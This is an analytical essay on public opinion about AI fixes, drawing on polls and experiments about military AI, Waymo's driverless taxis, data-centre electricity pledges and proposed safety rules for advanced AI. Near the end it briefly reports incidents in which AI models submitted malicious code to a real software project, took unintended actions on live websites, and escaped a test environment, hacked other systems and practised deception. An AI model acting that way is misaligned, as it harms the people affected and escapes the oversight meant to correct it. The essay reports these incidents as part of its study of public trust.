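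Jungherr and colleagues distinguish principled opposition from outcome-based opposition, which depends on how well the weapons work or how many civilians they kill. They took this distinction from earlier work by Michael Horowitz and Sarah Maxey, but measured only principled opposition. Their results therefore can't show what share of opponents would accept a more accurate weapon. The results do suggest that principle alone explains little of the opposition to military AI outside fully autonomous killing.

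People who saw greater risks from AI in general, such as job losses and threats to humanity, were slightly more supportive of its military use. They may think AI is too dangerous to leave to their country's enemies. If so, convincing them that AI is safe wouldn't make them more supportive of military AI, and might make it seem less urgent.

### When people have seen the algorithm win

All these surveys ask people to imagine AI's performance or judge it from a distance. An older line of experiments let people see how an algorithm performed. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey had participants forecast outcomes such as how well business students would do. Participants first saw forecasts made by a statistical model, a person, both or neither. They then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's future forecasts or a person's.

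Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had watched a model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human forecaster. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who had made the same mistake. Friis and Riley's survey presents the better AI as simply better, but real AI that outperforms people still makes mistakes that people can see.

The same researchers later found a way to reduce the aversion. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), people forecasting students' test scores were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts. It hardly mattered whether they could change a forecast by 10 percentiles or only 2. They also made more accurate forecasts than people without this option, because more of them used the model.

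Lingwei Cheng and Alexandra Chouldechova repeated the adjustment experiment in 2023 and mostly confirmed the result, though they had some trouble reproducing it. They also found that people became more willing to use a model if they could choose the type of algorithm behind it. By contrast, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019) that people often gave more weight to advice if they thought it came from an algorithm. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) reports research that tries to reconcile such findings and concludes that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans and don't think the decision needs to take account of them as individuals.

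People may still prefer a human to a capable AI system for decisions where they want individual treatment, such as lending or pretrial release. Elisabeth Paulson and Kirk Bansak asked 9,000 people to choose between a human and an algorithm for these two decisions. According to Search Engine Journal's *Harvard Found The Public Has Little Objection To AI Taking Search Marketers' Jobs*, people favored the human by 4.3 percentage points for loans and 7.6 points for pretrial release, even after the researchers accounted for performance.

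People's beliefs about accuracy mattered more. Among those who thought humans were better at these tasks, 37% chose the algorithm for pretrial release and 41% for loans. Among those who thought algorithms were better, 56% and 54% did. Over 40% of the people who thought the algorithm was better still chose the human, though Search Engine Journal interprets the results to mean that the preference for humans isn't a moral stance at all.

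These numbers give a rough estimate of how often doubt about accuracy decides people's choices. Suppose everyone who thought humans were better came to think the algorithm was better, and then chose it as often as the people who already thought so. For pretrial release, 19 of every 63 people who had chosen the human would switch, or 30%. For loans, 13 of every 59 would, or 22%. The true figures are probably lower, because people who like algorithms are also more likely to believe that they work well.

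More people who reject AI might accept an algorithm if users could adjust it, but the adjustment experiments covered only people using a forecast to earn money for themselves. A judge might accept an algorithm's recommendation more readily because he could overrule it, but that may not reassure the defendant, who couldn't.

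## Have fixes already made changed views of driverless cars and data centres?

Friis and Riley asked people to imagine AI that does a job better than a person. Driverless taxis are a real example, having carried the public in Phoenix since 2020 and crashed much less often than human drivers. Data centres are a different kind of test, because companies have promised to deal with complaints about electricity bills but residents can't yet see whether this will work.

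### The safety record

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, publishes its own comparison with human drivers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver. Waymo counts 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. That rate is 82% lower, which means about 841 fewer injury crashes than average drivers would have had over the same distance.

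Waymo bases the human figure on police reports of crashes on ordinary streets in the same areas. It gives more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most, then raises the figure because people don't report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that increase, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction about 74%. The average also includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a careful driver's rate would be lower than average too.

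The best outside check on Waymo's safety is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which car insurers fund. It uses crash reports that companies had to file between 2021 and 2024, and counts only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 of these in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer than human drivers would have had. It had 81% fewer injury crashes, almost the same as the company's own figure. The institute had to get the mileage from Waymo, and the other companies don't publish theirs.

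The results for single cities are less certain. IIHS found only 35% fewer crashes in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, but it counted a narrower category of crashes over a longer period and used a differently weighted average for comparison. Waymo's cars also haven't driven far enough to show much about deaths. At the national rate of a little over one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the same distance.

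### Most Americans think a human driver is safer

In May 2026, 65% of Americans thought it was safer to ride in a car driven by an average person, 7% thought a driverless car was safer, and 12% saw no difference, according to YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026). So at most about one in five thought driverless cars were at least as safe as human drivers.

Older polls don't show fear of self-driving cars falling as the technology improved. The longest series comes from the American Automobile Association (AAA), a motoring organisation. *Majority of Americans Fear Riding in Self-Driving Cars, Poll Finds* (Gajanan, 2017) reported that 78% were afraid to ride in a self-driving car. *Most Drivers Remain Fearful of Autonomous Vehicles* (Automotive Fleet, 2019) gives 63% for a later survey in 2017 and more than 70% for 2019. Fear later rose from 55% to 68% in a single year (CarList, *Self-Driving Technology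 Concerns On The Rise*) and was about 60% in 2025 (Puma, *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*). Changes of 13 or 15 points within a year don't reflect changes in crash rates.

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety has asked about 2,000 drivers a year a consistent set of questions. Its *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) shows that comfort with fully automated robotaxis and trust in full automation to prevent crashes both fell over that period. Comfort with fully automated trains rose, so drivers hadn't simply turned against automation. In 2025, 81% were extremely or very concerned about fully automated cars malfunctioning, a larger share than for any other concern.

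Many new cars can steer and control their speed while the driver stays in charge, and drivers did come to trust these systems more and worry about them less. The foundation also found 316 drivers who had answered the survey twice, about five years apart. Of those who first wanted a car that drives itself everywhere, 57% later preferred less automation, and of those who first wanted none, 49% later preferred some. Part of this would happen anyway, since people at either end of a scale can only move toward the middle. But it is also what we would expect if people come to like automation that they have used and can overrule.

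The record may have made a difference that the polls don't show. The polls are about self-driving cars in general, and people may be thinking of Tesla's driver-assistance system, which has been involved in fatal crashes. Waymo also drove roughly four-fifths of its driverless miles after 2024, too late to have had much effect on a poll series that ends in 2025.

Opinion may have started to move since. In September 2025, according to an earlier edition of YouGov's *Driverless Cars*, 19% expected the cars to be good for road safety and 39% expected them to be bad for it. By May 2026 the figures were 28% and 32%. The share who thought the cars would be bad for the job market, people's other main worry, was 43% both times. If the improvement on safety lasts, it will be the clearest sign that the cars' safety record is changing people's views.

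### San Francisco changed its mind

Opinion has changed far more in San Francisco, where driverless taxis are common. GrowSF's *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025) reports two polls that asked the city's voters the same question. In September 2023, 44% supported allowing driverless taxis and 51% opposed it. By July 2025, 67% supported it and 29% opposed it, and strong opposition had fallen from 35% to 16%.

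Opposition therefore fell by 22 points in San Francisco, while fear in the AAA's national survey fell by about 8 points between 2023 and 2025. The difference gives a local effect of roughly 14 points. The two polls asked different questions, so this crude difference-in-differences has the same flaw as the Vermont study. Still, anyone in the country could have read Waymo's crash figures, so if the figures alone had changed minds, the change should not have been so concentrated in a city where people see the cars.

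GrowSF, an advocacy group that favours the cars, credits the safety record and growing familiarity. The only direct evidence is that 30% of supporters said in their own words that the cars were safer than human drivers. That is 20% of all voters, compared with the 7% of Americans who chose the driverless car when YouGov listed it as an answer. Another 16% of supporters called the cars safer than ride-hailing services, though some of them may have been thinking of danger from the driver rather than crashes.

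Cruise, a rival company whose cars had also driven in the city, lost its permit after one of them dragged a pedestrian in October 2023. That probably helped too, because voters in 2025 were judging a different set of cars.

Some opposition to self-driving cars in San Francisco also seems to come from concerns that fewer crashes don't address. In a 2026 San Francisco Chronicle poll, which Mass Transit republished, 42% of voters called self-driving cars a good thing, 18% called them a bad thing, and 39% had mixed feelings. Among moderates, 54% called them good and 10% bad, while among progressives 25% called them good and 30% bad. The city's former transport chief attributed progressives' suspicion to the threat to jobs, and a self-driving car consultant also cited distrust of corporations.

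### What a ride changes

People who have ridden in a driverless car are much more comfortable with them than people who haven't. *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (Bishop, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey, and *America meets the self-driving car* (Batur and Pendyala) reports a survey of 8,567 adults from early 2026. The research company JD Power (2024) also separated non-riders in cities with robotaxis from the general population.

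| Survey | What it measured | Riders | Non-riders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bishop | Extremely or very comfortable riding | 40% | 5% |
| Batur and Pendyala | Comfortable riding alone | 72% | 21% |
| JD Power, 2024 | Confident in self-driving vehicles | 76% | 34% in robotaxi cities, 20% in the general population |

People who have ridden in driverless cars chose to do so, so their greater comfort doesn't show that a ride would convert most sceptics. In Batur and Pendyala's survey, 7% of adults had ridden in a driverless car and about 25% were comfortable riding alone in one. The riders could all have been comfortable beforehand, so the gap in comfort between riders and non-riders could be this large even if no ride had ever changed anyone's mind. Riders also differed from other adults in education and age. Among people with graduate degrees, 18% had ridden, compared with 3% of those with some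 college education, and people aged 25 to 44 were more than ten times as likely to have ridden as people over 65.

JD Power's 2023 study gives some idea of how much of riders' trust in driverless cars comes from who chooses to ride. CBT News reports that 51% of riders had high trust in the technology before the ride and kept it. That is a large share, given that only 20% of consumers nationally were comfortable with companies testing the cars on roads near them. But 47% of riders gained trust during a ride, according to JD Power (2023), so riding probably has some effect. These riders were already willing to try the cars, though, and people often misjudge how much their own views have changed.

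The 34% confidence among non-riders in robotaxi cities can't be due to who chose to ride. If anything, it understates confidence in those cities, because it leaves out the keenest residents. But companies don't pick cities at random, and the residents of San Francisco or Phoenix may have been more open to the cars before they arrived. A company could settle whether riding changes people's views by offering free rides to a random half of a group of reluctant people and asking both halves the same questions a month later.

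Three in four Americans want to be able to take over a driverless car if something goes wrong, and as many want communities to have a say in how transport uses AI. Batur and Pendyala found that people who had ridden in a driverless car were just as likely to want both as people who hadn't.

### California closes its freeways to Waymo

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes the two incidents behind the decision. Three cars drove into a construction closure on Highway 101, and another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. Waymo replied that the construction incident caused no injuries or collisions, then stopped freeway rides in every market. *Waymo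 Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that safety problems had already halted freeway rides in California once that year.

Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways, so the ban doesn't contradict the 82% figure. But people who saw the widely shared video of the highway patrol incident are unlikely to distinguish freeways from the roads the figure covers, and the research on trust suggests that one such story affects trust more than many months without incident. Some people may be reassured to see a regulator step in, though. No pollster seems to have published a survey taken since the ban, so the 2026 figures above all describe opinion before it.

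### Where the chain broke for driverless cars

The safety improvement in driverless cars is real, but most of the public isn't convinced of it. Only 19% think the cars are at least as safe as human-driven ones. YouGov found that 51% of Americans opposed driverless taxis in their own town, and 59% named technical malfunctions as a disadvantage. Suppose the same 59% of opponents cite malfunctions and, as a guess, that this is the decisive concern for half of them. If all of those people believed the cars were safe, opposition would fall by about 15 points. If only 19% of them did, it would fall by about 3 points, and probably less, since most of the people who already think the cars are safe probably support the taxis.

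Safety seems decisive for a fair number of people, though the evidence is patchy. In August 2025, YouGov found that 78% would choose a human taxi driver over a driverless one if price and convenience were equal. Techyes reports a March 2026 survey in which 32% would still prefer a human driver even if robotaxis were safe and cheaper. The pollsters and questions differ, and the second offer includes a lower price, but the gap is large enough to take seriously.

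The remaining objections are mostly about jobs. People named job losses as a disadvantage of driverless taxis as often as malfunctions (59% each). In 2021, around 85% of American adults expected driverless cars to lead to job losses, according to the study reported by KPBS (2026). A car that never crashed would make this problem worse, because companies would have one less reason to keep human drivers.

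### A promise to pay for electricity

The Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which companies signed in March 2026, addressed a prominent concern about data centres, their effect on utility costs. In Climate Power's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, and Pollution*, voters compared pairs of complaints about data centres and picked utility costs as the more worrying one 64% of the time.

Nobody seems to have asked opponents directly whether the pledge would change their minds. The closest evidence is a Rainey Center test of messages about data centres. The argument that new data centres bring their own power and recycle their water, which addresses people's two biggest complaints, had the highest net support, at 37%. But two arguments about unrelated benefits did almost as well, with 36% for lower property taxes for neighbours and 35% for construction jobs.

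Higher bills do seem enough to turn many current supporters against data centres. E&E News reports a poll in which 48% of people who had said they could support a local data centre would oppose it if costs rose by $25, and almost 60% would if costs rose by $50. Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026) puts support in one national poll at about 40%. If 48% of those supporters left over a $25 increase, support would drop by roughly 19 points.

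The opening formula omits the supporters a fix keeps from leaving, since it includes only the opponents it wins over and the supporters it alarms. A pledge that held bills down might help the companies a good deal by retaining supporters, even if it converted very few opponents. Good performance seemed to have the same effect in Mun and colleagues' study of uses of AI.

The pledge hasn't persuaded most people that their bills won't rise. In a Yale poll released three months later, 60% of registered voters still thought a nearby data centre would raise their electricity bills, according to Rewiring America's *Voters are skeptical of data centers, but they support Homegrown Energy* (2026). People seem to doubt the promise more than the idea of making technology companies pay more for their power. Only 15% in the Rainey Center's polling had thought the voluntary commitment was enough, while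 Third Way reports that 61% of voters thought prices would fall for working families if the law made the companies pay more for power. Fewer voters, 48%, thought a temporary ban on new data centres would lower electricity prices.

Opposition has not fallen since March either. In that month's Quinnipiac poll, 65% of Americans opposed a data centre in their community, and a later survey of 3,200 adults, in the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project*, found the same share. The institute, at the University of Virginia, says that support dropped from a little under half to about 20% in six months. This probably exaggerates the drop, because the earlier figure comes from other pollsters' surveys and support varies a lot with the wording of the question.

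### Forty votes out of 41

On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres. Data centres lost 40 of them, according to Stanciuc's *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (2026). Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report that only one town voted in their favour.

Measures usually reach the ballot because residents are already angry, so these votes overstate opposition in the country as a whole. It's also possible that some people who voted for restrictions would accept a data centre under strict conditions. But the companies' promise had been public for eight months, and almost every town that voted still chose restrictions.

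The votes can't show what the pledge achieved. It was a national promise, so it left out no towns that could serve as a control group, and nobody appears to have compared the projects of companies that signed with those of other companies. The measures might have passed by even wider margins without the pledge.

Reports of the campaigns mention many other objections. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) describes anger over pollution as well as utility costs, and *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) adds land use and local control. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that candidates in Texas attacked the state's sales tax exemption for data centres, which could cost a projected $3.3 billion. An organiser in El Paso said rural voters resented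 officials who claimed to have no money for schools while giving billions to data centres. Voters with that objection could believe the pledge and still vote for the restriction.

Many people also object to how data-centre deals are made. In a July poll of 2,202 registered voters for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), 75% were very or somewhat concerned that companies and officials negotiate these deals without enough public input, and 80% wanted the terms disclosed to local voters, including tax breaks and electricity arrangements. A company could meet this demand straight away by publishing its contracts, but residents who dislike the terms might become more opposed.

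Many people don't believe the promise about data centres and electricity bills, and those who do often have other reasons to object. It is not yet known whether bills are decisive for opponents, as they seem to be for many supporters. If the market monitor Joseph Bowring is right that even immediate action would take about two years to affect bills, residents won't see the effect on their own bills until 2028, after many towns have voted.

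## Would safety measures shift public opinion on advanced AI?

Most people can judge the safety of advanced AI (the most capable general-purpose systems and their expected successors) only by who vouches for it, as with nuclear waste. The data-centre pledge is different, because residents will eventually be able to check it against their own electricity bills. Pollsters have asked many people whether they want advanced AI delayed until it is safe. Experimenters have mostly tested smaller measures, such as a certificate for an automated financial adviser, with mixed results.

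### What "until proven safe" leaves out

The most quoted figure comes from a survey of 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 64% thought that superhuman AI should not be built until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be built. The institute campaigns for a ban on superhuman AI. Before answering, respondents read that such systems would far exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks, that supporters promised enormous benefits and that critics warned of extreme risks.

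The 64% combines two groups who would probably respond to a safety measure very differently. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the polling firm's full results, shows that 30% of adults thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, leaving 34% who wanted proof first. Fortune (2025) reported the whole 64% as wanting proof first, which almost doubles the share of adults whom proof could persuade.

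People were more open to "expert-level" AI, described in the survey as matching skilled professionals at a wide range of tasks. Only 17% said never, and 40% wanted proof first. So 70% of those who objected to expert-level AI wanted proof rather than ruling it out, compared with 53% for superhuman AI. Some of those who said never might accept exceptions if pressed, as many German opponents of GMO crops did.

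Even the 34% is probably too high as a forecast. Someone who wants no superhuman AI until it is proven safe has set a condition, but hasn't promised to support it once companies meet that condition. They might still object because it would take their job. The European question about nuclear waste at least asked opponents what they would think once their concern was addressed.

Support would also depend on how many people believed the proof. In the same survey, 16% supported developing superhuman AI under current conditions. If all of the 34% joined them, support would reach 50%. If only 46% of the 34% believed the proof, the same as the share of Finns who think nuclear waste can be safely buried in their bedrock, support would reach about 32%.

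The Future of Life Institute released the poll alongside its Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter from October 2025. Hardin (2026) describes the letter as calling for a prohibition until superintelligence is reliably safe and controllable and has public buy-in. Under that wording, even proof of safety wouldn't end the prohibition unless the public also agreed. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, told reporters that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. He presumably subtracted the 5% who wanted development as quickly as possible, so his figure includes people who were undecided and the roughly 11% who were content with development at a normal commercial pace.

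Other polls attach different conditions. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports that in the summer of 2025, 67% of Americans favoured pausing AI that can outperform humans at most tasks "until stronger regulations are in place", and 16% opposed this. Legislators could meet that condition by passing a law, even without proof that the AI was safe.

### Assurances that people say would help

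KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), a 47-country study with the University of Melbourne, asked people whether various assurances would make them more willing to trust an AI system. On average, 83% agreed. The right to opt out of having one's data used ranked highest, at 86%. Monitoring for accuracy, human power to override the system, staff training and laws on responsible use each got 84%. Assurance by an independent third party ranked lowest, at 74%, although independent audits are central to the commitments that AI companies made at the White House in September 2026.

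These answers are weak evidence of what would happen. People who already trust AI can agree too, and the other assurances scored so similarly that many respondents may have approved of anything that sounded responsible. In the 17 countries surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, the average share who agreed rose from 72% to 80%, while people's view of whether existing laws and safeguards were adequate did not change.

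Worldwide, 83% of people were also unaware of any law or policy on AI in their country. In the Czech Republic, only 5% knew of one in 2024, the year the European Union adopted its AI Act. People who thought the rules were adequate were much more likely to trust AI (a correlation of 0.67) and accept it (0.64), but causation could run in either direction, because people who like AI have less reason to find fault with the rules.

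### What people choose when a ban isn't the only protection

*The AI Safety Majority* (2026), published by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, reports a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters recruited from online panels. Of those polled, 82% agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control, and 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. It is hard to imagine why anyone would oppose an off switch, and the pollsters didn't say how one would work. The institute notes that researchers still treat reliable shutdown as an unsolved problem.

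The institute also made voters choose between two policies at a time, which tells us more.

| Choice | Chose the ban | Chose to go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AI more powerful than today's: ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| AI more powerful than today's: ban or mandatory standards | 21% | 66% |
| Local data centre: ban or no AI rules | 57% | 21% |
| Local data centre: ban or AI guardrails | 38% | 47% |

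The temporary ban on more powerful AI would last until research proved the systems safe. Support for it fell by 42 points, or two-thirds, when voters could choose mandatory standards instead. So most people who prefer the ban to no rules seem willing to accept binding rules without proof of safety. This is the best polling evidence that safety measures could win consent to further development. But the standards came with a description of what they would prevent, such as AI escaping human control, so voters didn't have to judge whether the standards would work.

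Guardrails were less persuasive on data centres, where support for a ban fell by only a third. Rules about AI don't address a data centre's effects on its neighbours' electricity bills or water supply. The guardrails package also included job protections such as worker retraining, so the poll can't show how much of the shift came from safety rules.

The institute also reports that 72% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans accept a local data centre with guardrails, but they had to choose between a regulated and an unregulated one. When voters could refuse, 47% accepted.

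### Wanting rules without wanting AI

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, measured how much people will give up for safety. In December 2025 they showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, put either governments or companies in charge, and applied either nationally or internationally. The researchers varied these features at random so they could measure how much each affected people's choices.

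People chose safety-first proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation-first ones, about 56% of the time compared with 44%. This understates the preference because, if each feature varied independently, both proposals had the same aim in half the pairs, so the aim couldn't affect the choice. For the average to be 56%, people must have chosen the safety-first proposal in about 62% of the remaining pairs (half of 50 plus half of 62 is 56). A proposal's aim mattered about four times as much as who was in charge. Still, 62% is well below the 82% who agreed with a statement about control when they didn't have to weigh it against anything else.

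Support for regulating AI was higher among people who thought AI was riskier, so it partly reflects worry, and a rise in support needn't mean that people are becoming more willing to accept AI. Someone who wants to ban fireworks might still support a minimum age for buying them. Similarly, some of the 86% who backed independent safety standards in the September Quinnipiac poll may prefer a ban on AI.

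### Certificates and mathematical proof

Experiments on safety measures have used ordinary products, where people can say how much they trust a system or decide what to do with it. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing how people respond when a system is "proven safe". Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system has a particular property for every possible input, whereas testing covers only the inputs that somebody tried.

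The researchers asked 520 people in Germany to imagine they had inherited €100,000 and could let an adviser invest any part of it. They randomly assigned each person one of four advisers: an AI with no assurance, an AI certified by TÜV (a German body known for inspecting cars), an AI mathematically proven to work correctly, or a certified human.

| Adviser | Trust (1 to 5) | Average investment |
|---|---|---|
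| AI, no assurance | 3.16 | €51,673 |
| AI, certified | 3.06 | €54,454 |
| AI, mathematically verified | 3.04 | €56,020 |
| Human, certified | 3.27 | €59,696 |

Neither trust nor investment differed among the three AI advisers by more than chance would explain. The groups had only about 130 people each, so verification could plausibly have lowered investment by as much as about €3,000 or raised it by as much as about €12,000. But trust scores were, if anything, lower with verification.

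Participants who got the verified adviser felt they understood it better but did not trust it more. Performance did affect trust, which differed substantially between participants told their money had grown by 10% a year and those told it had shrunk by 3% a year.

An earlier study, *In seal we trust* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), found that people wanted verification more than any other assurance, though they understood it least. In the later study, this kind of proof made no detectable difference to trust. The earlier study also found that seals generally didn't raise trust, except among people who trusted the institution issuing them.

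de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, got a more encouraging result. In three experiments, a "Trustworthy AI" label made people trust AI more and say they were more likely to use it, and a label that listed principles worked better than a plain one. The first experiment had only 128 participants, recruited through social media and direct messages, with an average age of 28, and the researchers measured intentions rather than actual use.

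One possible reason for the difference is that Tausch and colleagues told participants what each assurance did not cover. For example, they told participants that the adviser's certification didn't ensure the system worked correctly. If a bare label reassures people but an honest explanation doesn't, regulators who insist on accurate labels may persuade fewer people.

Labels can also reduce trust in products that don't have them. De Almeida and colleagues found that people trusted unlabelled systems less after seeing a labelled one. If two companies had their models audited and five did not, the audits could raise trust in the two and lower it in the other five, so the effect on attitudes to AI overall is uncertain.

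In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people used an AI system that tended to flatter its users, with either no label or one of three warnings. The two stronger warnings lowered trust slightly, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but had little effect on how far people followed the system's advice.

### Jobs and children before extinction

The safety measures that AI companies announce are often about catastrophe, such as AI escaping human control or helping someone build a weapon, but most people are moved more by other concerns. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages about AI risk on six themes. They showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages and asked which in each set would make them most and least likely to act, for instance by signing a petition. Jobs ranked first, followed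 by children and then weapons of mass destruction. Existential risk, the danger of human extinction, ranked last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups.

Several of the researchers, including the two lead authors, work for organisations that want the public to press for AI regulation, so they have an interest in finding an effective message. But they are worried about extinction themselves, so they might have hoped for a different result.

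The test measures only how strong messages are relative to each other, so extinction could rank last and still worry people, as it does. The researchers cite polls in which around 60% were concerned about losing control of AI, about the same as the 57% concerned about jobs. In the Bryson Gillette survey, 66% called potential extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, but every other risk on the list scored between 61% and 66%. People rate the risks about equally when they can object to all of them, and differences appear only when they have to choose.

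The reasons people give in their own words show the same pattern. In Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), 65% of Americans didn't trust AI to be safe. When asked how it was unsafe, 21% of those who gave a reason mainly mentioned errors and misinformation, 14% malicious use, 12% a lack of control and regulation, 9% jobs and the economy, and 8% AI becoming autonomous. A measure that only stopped AI from escaping human control would directly address the concern of the 8%. It might also reassure some of the 12%, but it wouldn't stop chatbots from making factual errors.

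A guarantee that AI can be controlled wouldn't address either of the two strongest themes in the message test. An AI system that reliably obeys its owner can still replace the owner's employees or keep a lonely teenager talking all night. Someone worried about those things could believe a safety report and still feel no better about AI.

### A promise to protect workers

Fixes for job losses have their own problems. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Some read nothing, and the rest read one of three statements by an invented politician. The optimistic statement predicted new jobs and promised to promote AI and automation. The pessimistic statement predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions and promised to protect workers. The third called the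 future uncertain and promised to do both.

Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The optimistic statement lowered that by 2.6 points, the pessimistic one raised it by 6.7, and the balanced one raised it by 4.0. The balanced statement is the closest to a fix for people's concerns, since it offers workers protection while development continues. It also made people 5.5 points more likely to mention job losses when explaining their answer, so the offer of protection seems to have reminded them of that risk.

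The balanced statement didn't necessarily turn people against AI. They wanted more policy, but the statement also made them 2.9 points more likely to give pro-market arguments about AI and made them less willing to sign any petition. The study didn't measure whether they became more willing to accept AI.

The effects didn't last. When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, they found no differences between the groups. Almost 43% of participants said they would sign a petition about AI and automation, but only about 3% did, although having to follow a link at the end of the survey probably put some people off.

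Benefits may matter as much as protection, as they seem to have for nuclear power. Nikolova and Angrisani (2025), in *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, had 1,491 Americans read about either AI advances or other scientific advances in medicine, linguistics and dating. People trusted the AI advances less, but the gap was smallest in medicine, where excitement best explained it. In the Bryson Gillette survey, 83% thought curing diseases was a good reason to develop expert-level AI. But people have to believe in the promised benefits. In *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious, focus group participants doubted many of the claims they heard about AI transforming health, food production and the economy.

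### Can anyone show the public that advanced AI is safe?

Formal verification needs a property that somebody can write down. For the financial adviser, that could be a rule that every risk-averse client gets a low-risk portfolio. Nobody has written an equivalent rule for "never deceives the people overseeing it" that covers everything an advanced AI system might do. For now, most evidence of safety has to come from testing, which shows how a system behaved in the situations testers set up.

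For most people, then, "proven safe" would mean that experts say it is safe. Respondents in the Bryson Gillette survey most often wanted international scientific organisations to decide whether and how to develop superhuman AI, with national regulators close behind. But *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) found that Americans' concerns about AI vary with their general trust in science, so a scientific consensus that AI is safe is likely to reassure some people much more than others.

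Honest testing also produces bad news. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute disclosed that an Anthropic model had submitted malicious code to a real software project during a test in July. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. People who trust the testers could take these disclosures as a sign that oversight works, but people who don't will mainly learn that AI misbehaves. Slovic's research on nuclear plants suggests that the bad news will affect opinion more than the evidence of oversight.

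In July and August 2026, Engagious ran two rounds of dial tests, in which participants turn a dial to show their reaction as they listen to a message. The first message cited warnings from the AI company heads Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, and was fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. The second round replaced the warnings with an account of an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and practised deception. Participants then found catastrophic risk much more plausible, and many were horrified.

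The researchers changed other parts of the script between rounds and gave no counts, so the size of the effect is unknown. The finding still fits the Waymo evidence, in which people responded more to what they had seen than to crash statistics.

Participants in the first round supported all six proposed safety policies, including a kill switch, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A government could therefore introduce such policies as routine precautions without first persuading people that AI might cause a catastrophe.

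### Looking for the incidents in the polls

It is still unclear whether the 2026 incidents changed national opinion. Pew's long-running question about concern and excitement is a good baseline because the answers had been steady for three years when Pew last reported them in June, before the incidents came to light. The September Quinnipiac poll came after the Hugging Face incident but before the October disclosures, and the October ABC News poll used different questions, so comparing the two can't show whether opinion changed.

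An incident's effect on public concern may be too small for a national poll to detect. Most of the Engagious participants hadn't heard of the Hugging Face incident before their session. If a quarter of adults heard about an incident and concern rose by 10 points among them, the national figure would rise by 2.5 points, within the usual margin of error for a poll of 1,000 people. A better test would be a difference-in-differences design, which would compare the change in concern among people who had heard of the incident with the change among people who hadn't, though people who follow AI news may differ in other ways.

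On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it was delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, which means getting AI to act as its developers intend. Pollsters have had only days to measure a reaction. Unlike a pledge, the delay requires a sacrifice from the company, and Tausch and colleagues cite the argument that people rely more on signals that are hard to fake. But it is a voluntary step by one company in an industry whose leaders most Americans distrust. The 67% who wanted a pause in the Verasight poll wanted it to last until the government had acted, so a company's six-week delay doesn't meet their condition.

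### Consent, alarm or neither

The case that safety measures would win consent rests mainly on forced-choice polling. Support for a ban on more powerful AI fell by two-thirds when voters could choose mandatory standards instead. If even a third of the voters who switched believed that real standards worked, opinion would shift by 14 points, more than in most of the experiments described above. The measures would need to persuade people who want AI restrained but not stopped, who seem to outnumber those who want it stopped. They would have to hear about the rules, however, and most people have never heard of the existing ones. The rules would also have to come from a body they trust.

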